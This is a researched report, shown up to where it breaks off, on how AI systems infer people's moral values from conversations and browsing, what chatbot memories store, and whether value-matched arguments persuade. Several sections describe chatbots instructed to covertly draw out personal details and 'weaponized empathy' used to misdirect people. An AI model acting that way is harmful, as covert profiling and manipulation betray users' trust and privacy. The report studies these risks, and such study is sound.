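# Privacy and manipulation risks of AI systems that profile users' moral values

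## What a moral value profile is, and why people worry about it

A value profile is a set of scores showing how much weight a person gives to each of several moral or personal values, such as fairness, loyalty, security or independence. Psychologists have compiled such profiles from questionnaires since the 1930s. Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, can try to estimate them from conversations in which people discuss their jobs, quarrels, fears and plans. People worry about privacy and manipulation because whoever holds the profile can use the same scores to give the person fitting advice, to write arguments that will appeal to them, or to decide how to treat them.

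### Values, beliefs, preferences, traits and parties

In everyday speech, people don't clearly separate values, beliefs and preferences. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) defines a value as what a person considers important, a belief as what she considers true, and a preference as what she chooses over something else. Suppose a woman looking for a flat cares a great deal about safety, which is a value. She thinks break-ins in the town have gone up, which is a belief and may be false. She chooses a third-floor flat over one on the ground floor, which is a preference. The preference alone does not reveal the value, since another buyer might choose the same flat for its view.

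Personality traits are lasting tendencies to think, feel and act in a certain way. The same woman may be a worrier who checks the front door twice before bed. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, distinguishes traits from values by what people offer as reasons. Being a worrier may explain the second check, but she would justify it by saying that her family's safety matters. *Personality Traits and Personal Values* (2015), a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found consistent though generally not large links between traits and values, and concluded that the two are distinct.

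Party affiliation is also different, because it is a tie to a group. The flat-hunter may vote for the party that promises more police, or for its rival because her parents always did. Her values may make one vote more likely, but they don't determine her choice.

Researchers also blur these distinctions. The European Social Survey (2023) notes that survey researchers usually measure values by asking about attitudes, or judgements about particular matters in religion, politics or work, partly because they have lacked a comprehensive theory of the underlying motives. Research on value profiles now relies mostly on two theories of these motives.

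### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory holds that human morality rests on five intuitions. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) describes them as care (concern for others), fairness (equal treatment), loyalty (defending one's group), authority (obeying those in charge) and purity (disgust and the avoidance of contamination). Everybody gives some weight to all five, but people and societies differ in which they put first.

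The standard test is the 30-item *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008). For half of the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their judgments of right and wrong, such as whether somebody suffered emotionally. For the other half, they rate how much they agree with a moral statement. Each foundation has six items, and the ratings add up to a score between 0 and 30. Two extra unscored questions are there to detect people who are not paying attention. According to the form, politically moderate Americans score on average 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. Liberals generally score a bit higher than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on the rest, and conservatives generally show the opposite pattern.

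The main criticism of the questionnaire is that it captures people's theories about their own morality. Someone can rate loyalty as highly relevant without judging any case of betrayal, and two people who rank the principles differently may still condemn the same acts. The format of the questions also affects the scores. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that their statistical model fitted much better once it allowed for the two kinds of item. Part of a person's care score therefore reflects how they answer relevance questions in general, regardless of how they feel about suffering.

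Culture complicates matters further. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports support for at least five foundations across 30 societies, but the individual items relate to those foundations differently in Western and non-Western cultures. A newer version of the theory has six foundations because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward in line with contribution). According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, people on the left give special priority to equality, while proportionality appeals to both left and right.

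### Schwartz values

Moral foundations cover only what people count as right and wrong. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme also covers pleasure, success and power, so a Schwartz profile is only partly a moral profile. His scheme is more common in cross-cultural work. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* counted 34 articles using it and 10 using moral foundations.

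Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, describes values as mental representations of the goals people need in order to survive, cooperate and keep their groups going. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as tradition and security, are compatible and can be served by the same action, while values on opposite sides, such as security and stimulation, conflict. Because the values form a continuum, researchers can divide the circle as finely as they need. The original theory had ten values, and the current one has 19, partly because it splits several of the old ones. For example, it splits security into personal security (safety in one's immediate surroundings) and societal security (stability in the wider society). It also splits benevolence, or care for the people close to one, into being dependable and being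 caring, and self-direction into freedom of thought and freedom of action.

The matching test is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 items, three for each value, and none contains the word "values". Each item describes a person in one sentence, for instance somebody who finds it important to have a good time, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The idea is that people can recognise their values in somebody else even if they have never put them into words. Most respondents finish in four to eight minutes. The score for a value is the average of the answers to its items.

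Critics mainly doubt whether these scores mean the same thing everywhere. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes how studies of a shorter, 21-item version could separate only seven values and could not show that national averages were comparable. The longer questionnaire separates the values better. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested it on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and could tell almost all 19 values apart in every group. They still could not establish that averages were comparable. If one country scores higher on tradition than another, the gap may come from how people there read or answer the questions. Some of the narrow scores are also unreliable. The three humility items were acceptably consistent with each other in only 4 of the 49 groups, and the personal security items in 16. Combining the narrow values into the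 original ten helps, since nine of the ten met the same standard in at least 44 groups.

### Scoring an invented user

Suppose the flat-hunter fills in the 57 items. On the broad values she averages 5.5 for security, 4.8 for benevolence and 3.9 for self-direction. Her average over all 19 values is 4.3. (The figures are invented for easy arithmetic.) Subtracting that average from each score gives what psychologists call centred scores:

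| Value | Her score (1–6) | Centred score | Typical group average, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5.5 | +1.2 | about +0.3 |
| Benevolence | 4.8 | +0.5 | about +0.75 |
| Self-direction | 3.9 | −0.4 | about +0.6 |

Centring removes differences in how people use the scale. A neighbour who marks nearly everything "very much like me" might also score 5.5 on security, but if her overall average is 5.4, her centred score is only +0.1. Security therefore hardly stands out for her, though it does for the flat-hunter. Schwartz also looks at relative scores because people act on trade-offs between values, so their choices depend on which of the competing values they rank higher. His scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centring and which should not.

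This woman scores well above her own average on security, somewhat above it on benevolence, and below it on self-direction. Her negative centred score on self-direction means she would more readily give it up when it clashes with her other values, not that she dislikes independence. Her score before centring was 3.9, just short of "moderately like me". The scores also fit the circle, where security is among the values that favour conserving and self-direction is among those that favour change.

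The last column of the table gives the median of the group averages from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups, with the two halves of each broad value combined. Her benevolence is a little below that median, even though its centred score is positive. Her combination of high security and low self-direction looks unusual. These comparisons are loose, because individuals vary far more than group averages do. Schwartz and Cieciuch also decline to call the figures norms, since most groups were convenience samples and averages can't be safely compared across cultures.

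The three numbers don't show how she votes or what she will do next, and a single security score doesn't show whether she fears burglars or the collapse of public order. Steinert points out that two people can both endorse loyalty or honesty but interpret it differently, or agree on what it means but differ over how to achieve it. Priorities also shift with the setting, as Schwartz acknowledges, so the same person may put security first at home and take risks at work.

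### Declared, stored and inferred profiles

How a system obtained the scores matters as much as the scores themselves. If the woman answers the questionnaire herself, the result is a declared profile. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used declared profiles from 959 Americans who completed the 57 items. If a chatbot works out from her questions about door locks, fixed-rate mortgages and pension rules that she values security highly, the result is an inferred profile. Yun and colleagues studied inferred profiles with 20 people who had texted a chatbot for a month. How accurate such inferences are is a separate question.

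A stored profile is one that a system keeps on record, however it got the scores. It can take the form of notes instead of a table. Many chatbots have a memory, which is a set of notes about a user that the system draws on in later conversations. A note that the user worries about the safety of her street is already part of a value profile.

A person who declares her values knows she has done so, and she can leave questions blank or shade her answers. She may be unaware of an inferred profile and so have no chance to correct it. A stored profile can remain after the information has served the purpose she gave it for, or after the period of her life it described.

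### Why values may be more sensitive than shopping tastes

A value profile adds to the purchase records companies have long kept, partly because values last longer than buying habits. A shopper can switch coffee brands in an afternoon, but people tend to see their values as part of who they are and seldom question them. Values can still change. Steinert describes research that followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who moved to Britain, and found that their values shifted to fit their new lives, most of all among the migrants. Threats can make security more important to people for a while, and ageing tends to make novelty less appealing. Even so, a leaked profile will probably describe the person reasonably well for years.

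Values also apply across situations. Schwartz (2022) counts this among their defining features, along with the emotion they arouse when they come into play. A strong concern for security can affect how someone thinks about insurance, where to live, immigration policy and whether to leave a steady job, so an estimate of it is useful to many different parties, whereas a taste for Italian food is useful mainly to restaurants.

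The greatest concern is the link between moral values and politics and religion. In the United States, people on the left and right differ on average in their scores on the moral foundations. In Schwartz's scheme, religiosity is most associated with valuing tradition and least with valuing hedonism. The review *Personal Values Across Cultures* (2022) also links values to prejudice and to political and environmental behaviour. A value profile is therefore evidence, though weak evidence in any single case, about matters that many people choose not to disclose to strangers. Shopping records can also be revealing, since a regular order of kosher meat is strong evidence of a person's religion, but one small set of value scores relates to more of a person's life.

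### The case for concern

The worry about AI systems that profile moral values can be stated as an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems can infer people's moral values from what they write and do.
2. Messages matched to a person's values persuade better than generic ones.
3. Using inferred values in this way manipulates people or discriminates against them.
4. Current law does not prevent it.

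If all four premises hold, people face a harm they can hardly see and can do little to stop. Each premise could fail separately, with different consequences for the argument. If messages matched to people's values persuade no better than others, a campaign gains little by telling the flat-hunter that its energy policy will keep the lights on and telling her neighbour that the same policy means freedom from big suppliers. An employer or insurer could still sort people by their values, though, since sorting requires no persuasion. Inaccurate inference would also weaken the case for persuasion, but unequal treatment could still do harm, because a person can lose a job or a loan to a false estimate as easily as to a true one. If the law already forbids the worst uses, the remaining problem is enforcement.

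But good advice may need the same information. Suppose the woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her salaried job and go freelance. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that such questions often have no single correct answer and that a helpful reply depends on who is asking. This is the motive for personalised alignment, which adapts an AI system's answers to the individual user's values. An adviser who knows that she ranks security far above self-direction would focus on savings, sick pay and notice periods, while a salesman could use the same knowledge to choose which of her fears to exploit. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for the harmful version, in which a system uses its apparent understanding of a person to deceive or misdirect her, but they also think that systems with knowledge of people's values could help those people reflect on themselves. Keeping her values from every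 AI system would prevent the helpful uses as well as the harmful ones.

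## How well moral values can be inferred from behaviour and conversation

AI systems can estimate people's moral values better than chance, but the estimate for any one person is often wrong. A company with estimates for a million customers can still learn something useful about them as a group. Most of the evidence comes from studies of personality or party affiliation, and very few researchers have compared an AI system's estimates with people's own answers to a values questionnaire.

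### Two ways to infer values

The older method is to train a model specifically to infer moral values. Researchers record what several thousand people do online, ask the same people to complete a moral values questionnaire, and run a program that looks for patterns linking the two. The program may find, for example, that people who often open a Bible app tend to score high on purity. It can then estimate a purity score for someone who uses the app but hasn't taken the questionnaire. Each pattern is usually weak, but the program combines many of them.

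A large language model doesn't need this special training. The text it learned from already links talk of door locks and fixed-rate mortgages with a concern for safety, so anyone can ask it for an estimate in a written prompt, even with no questionnaire data. *Value Faces* (2026), a study of how people present themselves in different relationships, prompted a model to read part of a chat, write a sentence about the author for each Schwartz value, and rate the author on each value from 1 to 5.

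*Value Faces* compared the ratings that 12 models gave for 245 conversations. Two models typically came within a point of each other on a single rating. Their overall profiles also ranked the values in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81. (A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.) But this agreement doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because the models learned from much the same text and may share the same stereotypes.

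Many other studies measure the values that a text expresses, which may differ from the values its author holds. For example, a person can write a post that appeals to loyalty without caring much about loyalty. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes earlier work that built profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label posts for all 19 Schwartz values with a single prompt. Skórski (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that models with special training still beat prompted ones at detecting moral foundations in posts. To check whether an estimate fits the person, researchers need that person's own questionnaire scores.

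### Likes, browsing histories and status updates

In 2013 Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 people to predict their sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes, and according to *Toward Psychoinformatics* they were right in more than 80% of cases. Personality was harder to predict, and their estimates correlated at between 0.29 and 0.43 with people's scores on the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability). Later work with other digital traces did about as well. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis that found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

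The largest early test on moral values used browsing and phone records. Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting demographics, moral foundations, and human values from digital behaviours*, recruited 7,633 Americans who roughly matched the national population. For a month, 5,008 shared their desktop browsing and 2,625 shared their phone browsing and app use. The researchers kept only the names of the websites, such as wikipedia.org, not the individual pages. An internet provider or mobile carrier has access to the same kind of data.

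All the participants also filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Kalimeri and colleagues split them at the median into a high and a low half on each value, and trained a model to tell the halves apart. They measured its success by a statistic known as AUROC. If one picks a random person from the high half and another from the low half, AUROC is the chance that the model ranks the high scorer above the low scorer. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. These were the best results from any of the data sources:

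| Characteristic | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Purity | 0.67 |
| Authority | 0.66 |
| Loyalty | 0.63 |
| Care | 0.62 |
| Fairness | 0.58 |
| Schwartz: tradition | 0.60 |
| Schwartz: security | 0.58 |
| Schwartz: self-direction | 0.57 |
| Schwartz: benevolence | 0.56 |
| Gender | 0.90 |
| Ethnicity | 0.74 |
| Age group | 0.71 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.70 |

The model predicted gender very well but moral values only a little better than chance. More websites per person would not have helped much, since the model's performance mostly levelled off at about 40. Some of the best predictors are easy to explain. People who used a Bible app scored higher on purity, visitors to an animal rescue site scored higher on care, and readers of the Huffington Post scored lower on authority. Others are harder to explain, such as mobile hotspot use, which was linked to a high care score.

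Researchers had long treated people's moral language as a sign of their moral concerns, but *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to check this against individual questionnaire scores. It used 107,798 Facebook status updates from 2,691 people who had also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. People's language reflected their moral concerns, but to very different degrees. Across a range of methods, purity was the easiest foundation to infer from language and fairness was consistently the hardest.

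Kalimeri and colleagues also found that purity was the easiest foundation to infer and fairness the hardest, although they used no text. The likely reason is that people who value purity tend to have distinctive habits, such as reading scripture, while nearly everyone complains about unfairness, so those complaints do little to help a model identify who cares most about it. According to PsyPost's *Everyday talk contains less moral content than assumed, study finds*, fairness accounted for 47.5% of the moral content in a large set of Facebook posts.

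Openly moral talk is also rare. Research reported by PsyPost found it in 3.9% of everyday conversation and 2.2% of Facebook posts, although people guessed that it made up about a fifth of their talk. A system that relied on moral statements would therefore have little evidence to use. However, Kennedy and colleagues found that moral concerns are associated with differences in emotional and social language, so people can reveal something about their moral concerns without discussing right and wrong.

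A system can also misjudge people's values because they may speak differently to different audiences. *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which right-leaning Reddit users moralised more about politics among allies, while left-leaning users' tone stayed fairly steady. A model that analysed posts from only a conservative forum might therefore overestimate how strongly its members feel.

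### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation of 0.3 sounds abstract, but it is easy to convert into a rate of right and wrong answers. Suppose a company sorts people into a high and a low half on security. If true and estimated scores both follow the bell curve of a normal distribution and correlate at *r*, the share of people in the correct half is

share correct = ½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

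with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = 0.3, arcsin(0.3) is about 0.305, and dividing by π gives 0.097. The company therefore gets about 60% of people right, against 50% for a coin toss.

The formula comes from representing the true score and the estimate as two arrows from one point, separated by an angle whose cosine is *r*. Each person corresponds to a random direction and counts as high on a score if that direction lies within 90 degrees of that score's arrow. The probability that the two scores put a person in different halves is the angle between the arrows divided by 180 degrees. When *r* is 0.3, the angle is about 72.5 degrees, so the error rate is about 40%.

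| Correlation | Right half | Wrong half, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 403 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 333 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 253 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 144 |

Under the same assumption, Kalimeri and colleagues' AUROC of 0.67 for purity corresponds roughly to a correlation of 0.37, which would correctly place 62% of people above or below the median. Their AUROC of 0.58 for fairness corresponds roughly to a correlation of 0.18, which would correctly place 56%.

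Getting a whole profile right is harder than getting one value right. The flat-hunter is high on security, fairly high on benevolence and low on self-direction. If a system has a 60% chance of placing her correctly on each value, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The errors would actually be related, because the values are, but a full profile would still be more likely to contain a mistake than any single score.

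Someone who uses these estimates on many people at once can tolerate the errors. Suppose a campaign has estimates for a million people that correlate at 0.3 with the truth, and sends a message about safety to the 100,000 with the highest estimated scores on security. About 71% of them would value security more than the median person does, compared with half of a randomly chosen group. The campaign benefits considerably, even though it misjudges about 29,000 recipients. But when an employer rejects a single applicant because of the same kind of estimate, neither of them can offset a mistake with correct judgments about other people.

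Random errors tend to cancel out when a company averages its estimates over a large group, but a consistent bias remains. If a model overestimates everyone's love of independence, the group's average will be too high no matter how many people it includes.

### Political party from posts on other subjects

The clearest recent evidence that language models can infer hidden characteristics concerns party affiliation. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to guess whether the author of a text was closer to the Republicans or the Democrats. They gave the models no training examples from users whose party was known.

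The texts came from Debate.org, a forum for formal debates, and Reddit. The Debate.org texts were by 3,511 users who had stated their party in their profiles. On Reddit, the researchers chose about 2,000 users whose comments were well received in a conservative or a Democratic forum, and collected what they had written elsewhere on the site. They separated texts about politics from texts on other subjects, such as religion, science, music and cars.

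GPT-4o inferred users' party from their non-political texts alone with an F1 score of 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. Random guessing would give about 0.5. For Republicans, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's "Republican" guesses that are correct and the share of actual Republicans that it finds. This mean is low if either share is low, so a model can't score well by calling everyone a Republican. Lee and colleagues averaged the scores for the two parties. If a model makes equally many mistakes in both directions, F1 equals the share of users it classifies correctly, so the scores correspond to roughly 69% on Debate.org and 80% on Reddit.

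Single texts were much less revealing. On Reddit, GPT-4o scored only 0.606 when it judged each non-political text separately. The improvement came from pooling its guesses, particularly the confident ones. The model rated its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. It did about as well as chance on the texts where it was least confident and scored above 0.8 where it was most confident. The best method therefore took a majority vote among only a user's highest-confidence texts.

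An invented example shows why using only the more informative texts helps. Suppose a user has written nine texts. The model guesses correctly 80% of the time from each of the three about religion, but only 50% of the time from each of the six about films. If it goes with the majority of all nine guesses, it is right about 74% of the time, because the film guesses sometimes outnumber the better ones. If it uses only the three religion texts, it is right about 90% of the time. Real gains are smaller because the errors aren't independent. Someone with an unusual mix of opinions, for example, may mislead the model in every text. On Debate.org, the method improved the score by only 0.066 over single texts, while using about 30% of what each user had written.

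Texts on some subjects were far more revealing than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from texts about religion, almost as high as its 0.750 from texts about politics. It scored 0.698 for science and 0.687 for health. Texts about sport, music, fashion and films were generally less revealing. The model's guesses tended to be confident when a text mentioned Tesla, Taylor Swift or "abortion". Both parties used the word "abortion" about equally often, which suggests that the model relied on how people used words as well as on which words they chose. The results also held when the researchers removed any text that might contain explicit politics.

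These users were probably easier to classify than most. They had either announced their party or won approval in a partisan forum, and the models had to choose between only two answers. In Kalimeri and colleagues' data, the best AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.60 when the model had to classify libertarians and independents as well.

Even a correct guess about someone's party is only a rough guide to their values, since a Democrat may still believe strongly in obeying authority. To infer them more accurately, a system needs evidence about the individual, and conversations with chatbots may contain more of it than public posts do.

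### Personality from conversations

The largest study of this kind tried to infer personality. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people who had also taken a personality test. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to sort people into three levels on each of the Big Five traits. The model beat random guessing in several cases but not all.

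For extraversion, the model's accuracy in conversations about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If there were three equally common levels of extraversion, for example, the baseline would be one in three, and a 44% gain would raise accuracy to only 48%. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the study's best result was 61%. Longer chat histories gave better results. The researchers considered the risk to individuals small but saw major risks at large scale, such as propaganda campaigns that use people's personality data.

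Other tests on conversations have also given modest results. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had people talk to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. When the conversation was fairly natural, the chatbot's estimates correlated with people's personality scores at 0.218 on average, enough to place about 57% of them on the correct side of the median. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) had found an average correlation of 0.29 when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made estimates from Facebook posts. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three newer models on 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They concluded that the models were still limited at this task and urged caution about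 using them in psychology and medicine.

These studies show that ordinary conversations reveal something about lasting psychological characteristics, and that personal topics and longer histories can reveal more. This probably applies to values too, but the accuracy figures are harder to apply to them. Traits and values are only loosely related, so a system can't simply infer one from the other. Kalimeri and colleagues also think that morals are harder to detect than personality. Extraverts meet and message more people, which a program can count, but a concern for fairness can take many forms and may appear only when something provokes it.

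### Twenty users and their own value scores

Yun, Su and Wang's month-long experiment is the most direct test of whether values can be inferred from conversation. They built a chatbot called Day on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and told it to behave like a curious friend, without mentioning values in its instructions. The 20 participants, mostly students and young professionals whom the researchers found through their own networks, sent Day an average of 159 messages each about their jobs, hobbies, friends and worries. An AI model then read each person's conversations and answered the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire on that person's behalf.

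The model's answers matched the participants' own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Coming within one point is fairly easy on a six-point scale, since answering 4 to every question would do so whenever the participant's answer was 3, 4 or 5. The researchers also report a correlation of about 0.58 between the two sets of scores. They calculated it from results combined by value, so it mainly shows that the model could tell which values tended to be strong or weak in this group, not how well it described any one member.

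A better measure for individuals is weighted kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce and penalises big misses more than small ones. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The results for some of the 19 values were as follows:

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
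| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Benevolence: caring | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Self-direction: action | 42.9% | 73.0% | 0.32 |
| Security: personal | 23.8% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Security: societal | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Self-direction: thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For freedom of thought, the model came within a point three times out of four, yet its kappa was almost zero. This can happen when nearly everyone rates a value highly, because a model that gives everyone a high score will usually be close without distinguishing between people. The questionnaire may also have contributed. Participants' answers to the three items on freedom of thought were barely consistent with each other, so the model had no stable score to match.

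The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. A system with this bias would tend to make the flat-hunter look more like other people, since the most unusual thing about her is how low she scores on self-direction.

The model's written reasons for its answers show where some mistakes came from. One participant rated the importance of his country's stability 5 out of 6, but the model predicted a 2 because he never talked about it. Another participant had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab, and the model cited this as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy. But the model correctly predicted a third participant's 5 for national stability from his taste for strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school, although national security had never come up.

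When the model's answers differ from a person's own, the error is sometimes in the person's answers. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's, five of the 20 preferred the model's. One of them realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale. But a fluent explanation can also make people doubt a correct answer. After reading the model's reasoning, the man who had given his country's stability a 5 began to question his score.

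With only 20 people, most of them in their early twenties, the study can't give a reliable accuracy figure for the general public. No large study appears to have checked current models' estimates against people's own scores on either of the main values questionnaires. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) both use a much larger set of conversations, the ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated. But the accompanying surveys covered demographic facts such as age, gender and country, so researchers can't use them to check whether a model has judged someone's values correctly.

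The models in all these studies are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may pick up subtler clues, and people now give chatbots longer histories, so the published figures could understate how well values can be inferred today. Even a much better model would have trouble inferring values that a user never touches on.

### What chatbots already store

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 notes from ChatGPT's memory. The data came from 80 regular users, mainly in Europe and the United States, who requested it under EU data protection law and shared it with the researchers. Of these users, 65 had at least one note.

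ChatGPT created 96% of the notes without being asked to remember something. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed a few that users phrased differently, but probably not enough to change the result much.

About 52% of the notes contained psychological information, and nearly all the people with notes had at least one such note. One example in the study recorded a user's fear of failure, especially in major career decisions. Among the psychological notes, 73% described desires, which include preferences and long-term goals, and 11% described beliefs, which in the researchers' scheme include values. Passing moods were less common. Because Schwartz's values are goals, these notes are useful for building a value profile.

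About 28% of the notes contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% contained special category data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, which the law protects more strictly. Health was by far the most common special category. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asked it to. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on these legal categories, compared with 93% on the psychological categories.

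Most of the notes were accurate. GPT-4o, which also did this check, classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing something the user had written, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak or no support. In one of the weaker cases, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. A stored profile of this kind therefore consists mainly of things people said, but they said them to get help with tasks like writing a cover letter or planning meals, and few asked for a lasting record.

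The audit covers a single product, and OpenAI can change what it saves. It covers only the notes ChatGPT saved, which drew on fewer than a tenth of the messages in the conversations that produced notes. When Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate the note-taking, they found that notes on every message would have exposed even more sensitive information. They also tested a tool that rewords messages to leave such details out. A company that keeps the full conversations can reanalyse them later with a better model.

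### Drawing people out

The chatbots discussed so far mostly relied on whatever users happened to tell them, but a chatbot can also steer the conversation. In Peters and colleagues' experiment, one version had instructions to bring up subjects that would reveal personality. The average correlation between its estimates and people's scores rose from 0.218 to 0.443, which raises the share of people correctly placed in the upper or lower half of scores from about 57% to 65%. Participants found these conversations no less pleasant than the others, so their enjoyment would not have alerted them to the profiling.

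In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan and colleagues divided 502 people among different chatbots, some of which were instructed to extract personal details. They found that these chatbots could get people to disclose more about themselves. The groups had similar attitudes to privacy, so the difference wasn't due to one group being more guarded. The experiment concerned personal information in general, but a chatbot that can get someone to talk about her family and income could presumably also draw out her moral values by asking what she would never forgive in a friend, or why she left her last job.

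Many users don't seem to realise how much their casual remarks reveal when combined. Yun and colleagues showed each participant a map of the topics and feelings that an AI model had extracted from the month's conversations. Several were impressed, and some felt exposed. One woman said that the chatbot, Day, had seemed like a person, but "in the background ... Day was taking notes". In the survey afterwards, 18 of the 20 agreed that the map was accurate. Most said they hadn't felt uneasy about seeing their conversations analysed, but 17 worried about companies using the technology to create value profiles.

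Tools that show people such inferences can help them decide what to share, but can also be used to profile them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) used one to show ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own histories. Because others could adapt the method for surveillance or advertising, the researchers released their code with invented examples and no participant data.

A system could begin to build value profiles of people who have never spoken to it from what its users say about them. One of Yun and colleagues' participants discussed her mother's politics with Day, and another described his roommate's habits. Users can at least read and delete the notes ChatGPT saves about them, but the people they discuss can't do the same for notes about themselves.

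## Whether arguments matched to a person's morals persuade better

Arguments that fit people's moral values sometimes persuade them better than other arguments, but the advantage is usually small, and several careful experiments have found none. Most of the research so far has used messages written by the researchers, which leaves further questions about messages written by AI.

### One policy, two arguments

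Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of the moral values the audience already holds. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, wrote two such arguments against cutting the US military budget. The first, based mainly on loyalty, is that patriotic Americans have banded together to defend what they hold dear and that a strong military unites them in hard times. The second, based mainly on fairness, is that the military defends human rights around the world and protects poor people as well as rich ones. Both support the same policy, so a campaign could send each voter the version that better matches their values.

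People rarely reframe arguments to fit their audience's morals without prompting. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, and offered those who succeeded a chance of a $50 bonus. Only 9% appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, while 74% appealed to care or fairness. About a third contradicted a conservative value, for example by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. If reframing works, most campaigners are probably missing an opportunity that a value profile could help them take.

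### Why a matched argument might work

Matched arguments may persuade because they make a position look more consistent with the reader's own values, as Feinberg and Willer's 2015 experiments suggest. Jansson and Strimling describe this as resolving a conflict. Someone who values loyalty but wants to cut military spending feels some discomfort when she reads a good loyalty-based argument against the cuts, and she can change her mind about the budget more easily than she can stop valuing loyalty. Feinberg and Willer also suggest that moral arguments may escape close scrutiny because they trigger gut feelings, which matters for whether reframing arguments this way is manipulative.

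Feinberg and Willer (2013) raised another possible explanation in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*. Conservatives who read an environmental message about purity may have been more receptive because they took its author for a fellow conservative.

These explanations have different implications for privacy. If an argument persuades mainly because it feels like a fit with a person's values, a campaign gains from knowing each person's values. If it persuades mainly because it sounds like it comes from a member of the person's group, the campaign only needs to know which group the person belongs to. Most of the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations because they compare liberals with conservatives, who differ in both values and group.

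### The founding experiments

In their 2013 paper, Feinberg and Willer showed that American environmental campaigners talk mostly about harm and care in online videos and newspaper opinion pieces. They then randomly assigned 308 people to read one of three texts. The care text described the destruction of nature and the need to protect it. The purity text described how contaminated the environment had become and the need to clean it up. The neutral text was a history of neckties.

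More conservative readers scored 0.60 points higher on a scale of environmental attitudes after reading the purity text than after the care text, and 0.39 points higher than after the history of neckties. The purity text also closed the gap between liberals and conservatives on this scale. Results for support of environmental laws were similar, except that the difference between the purity and necktie texts fell just short of statistical significance. The gap in belief in global warming narrowed but remained. Liberals' environmental attitudes were about the same whichever text they read.

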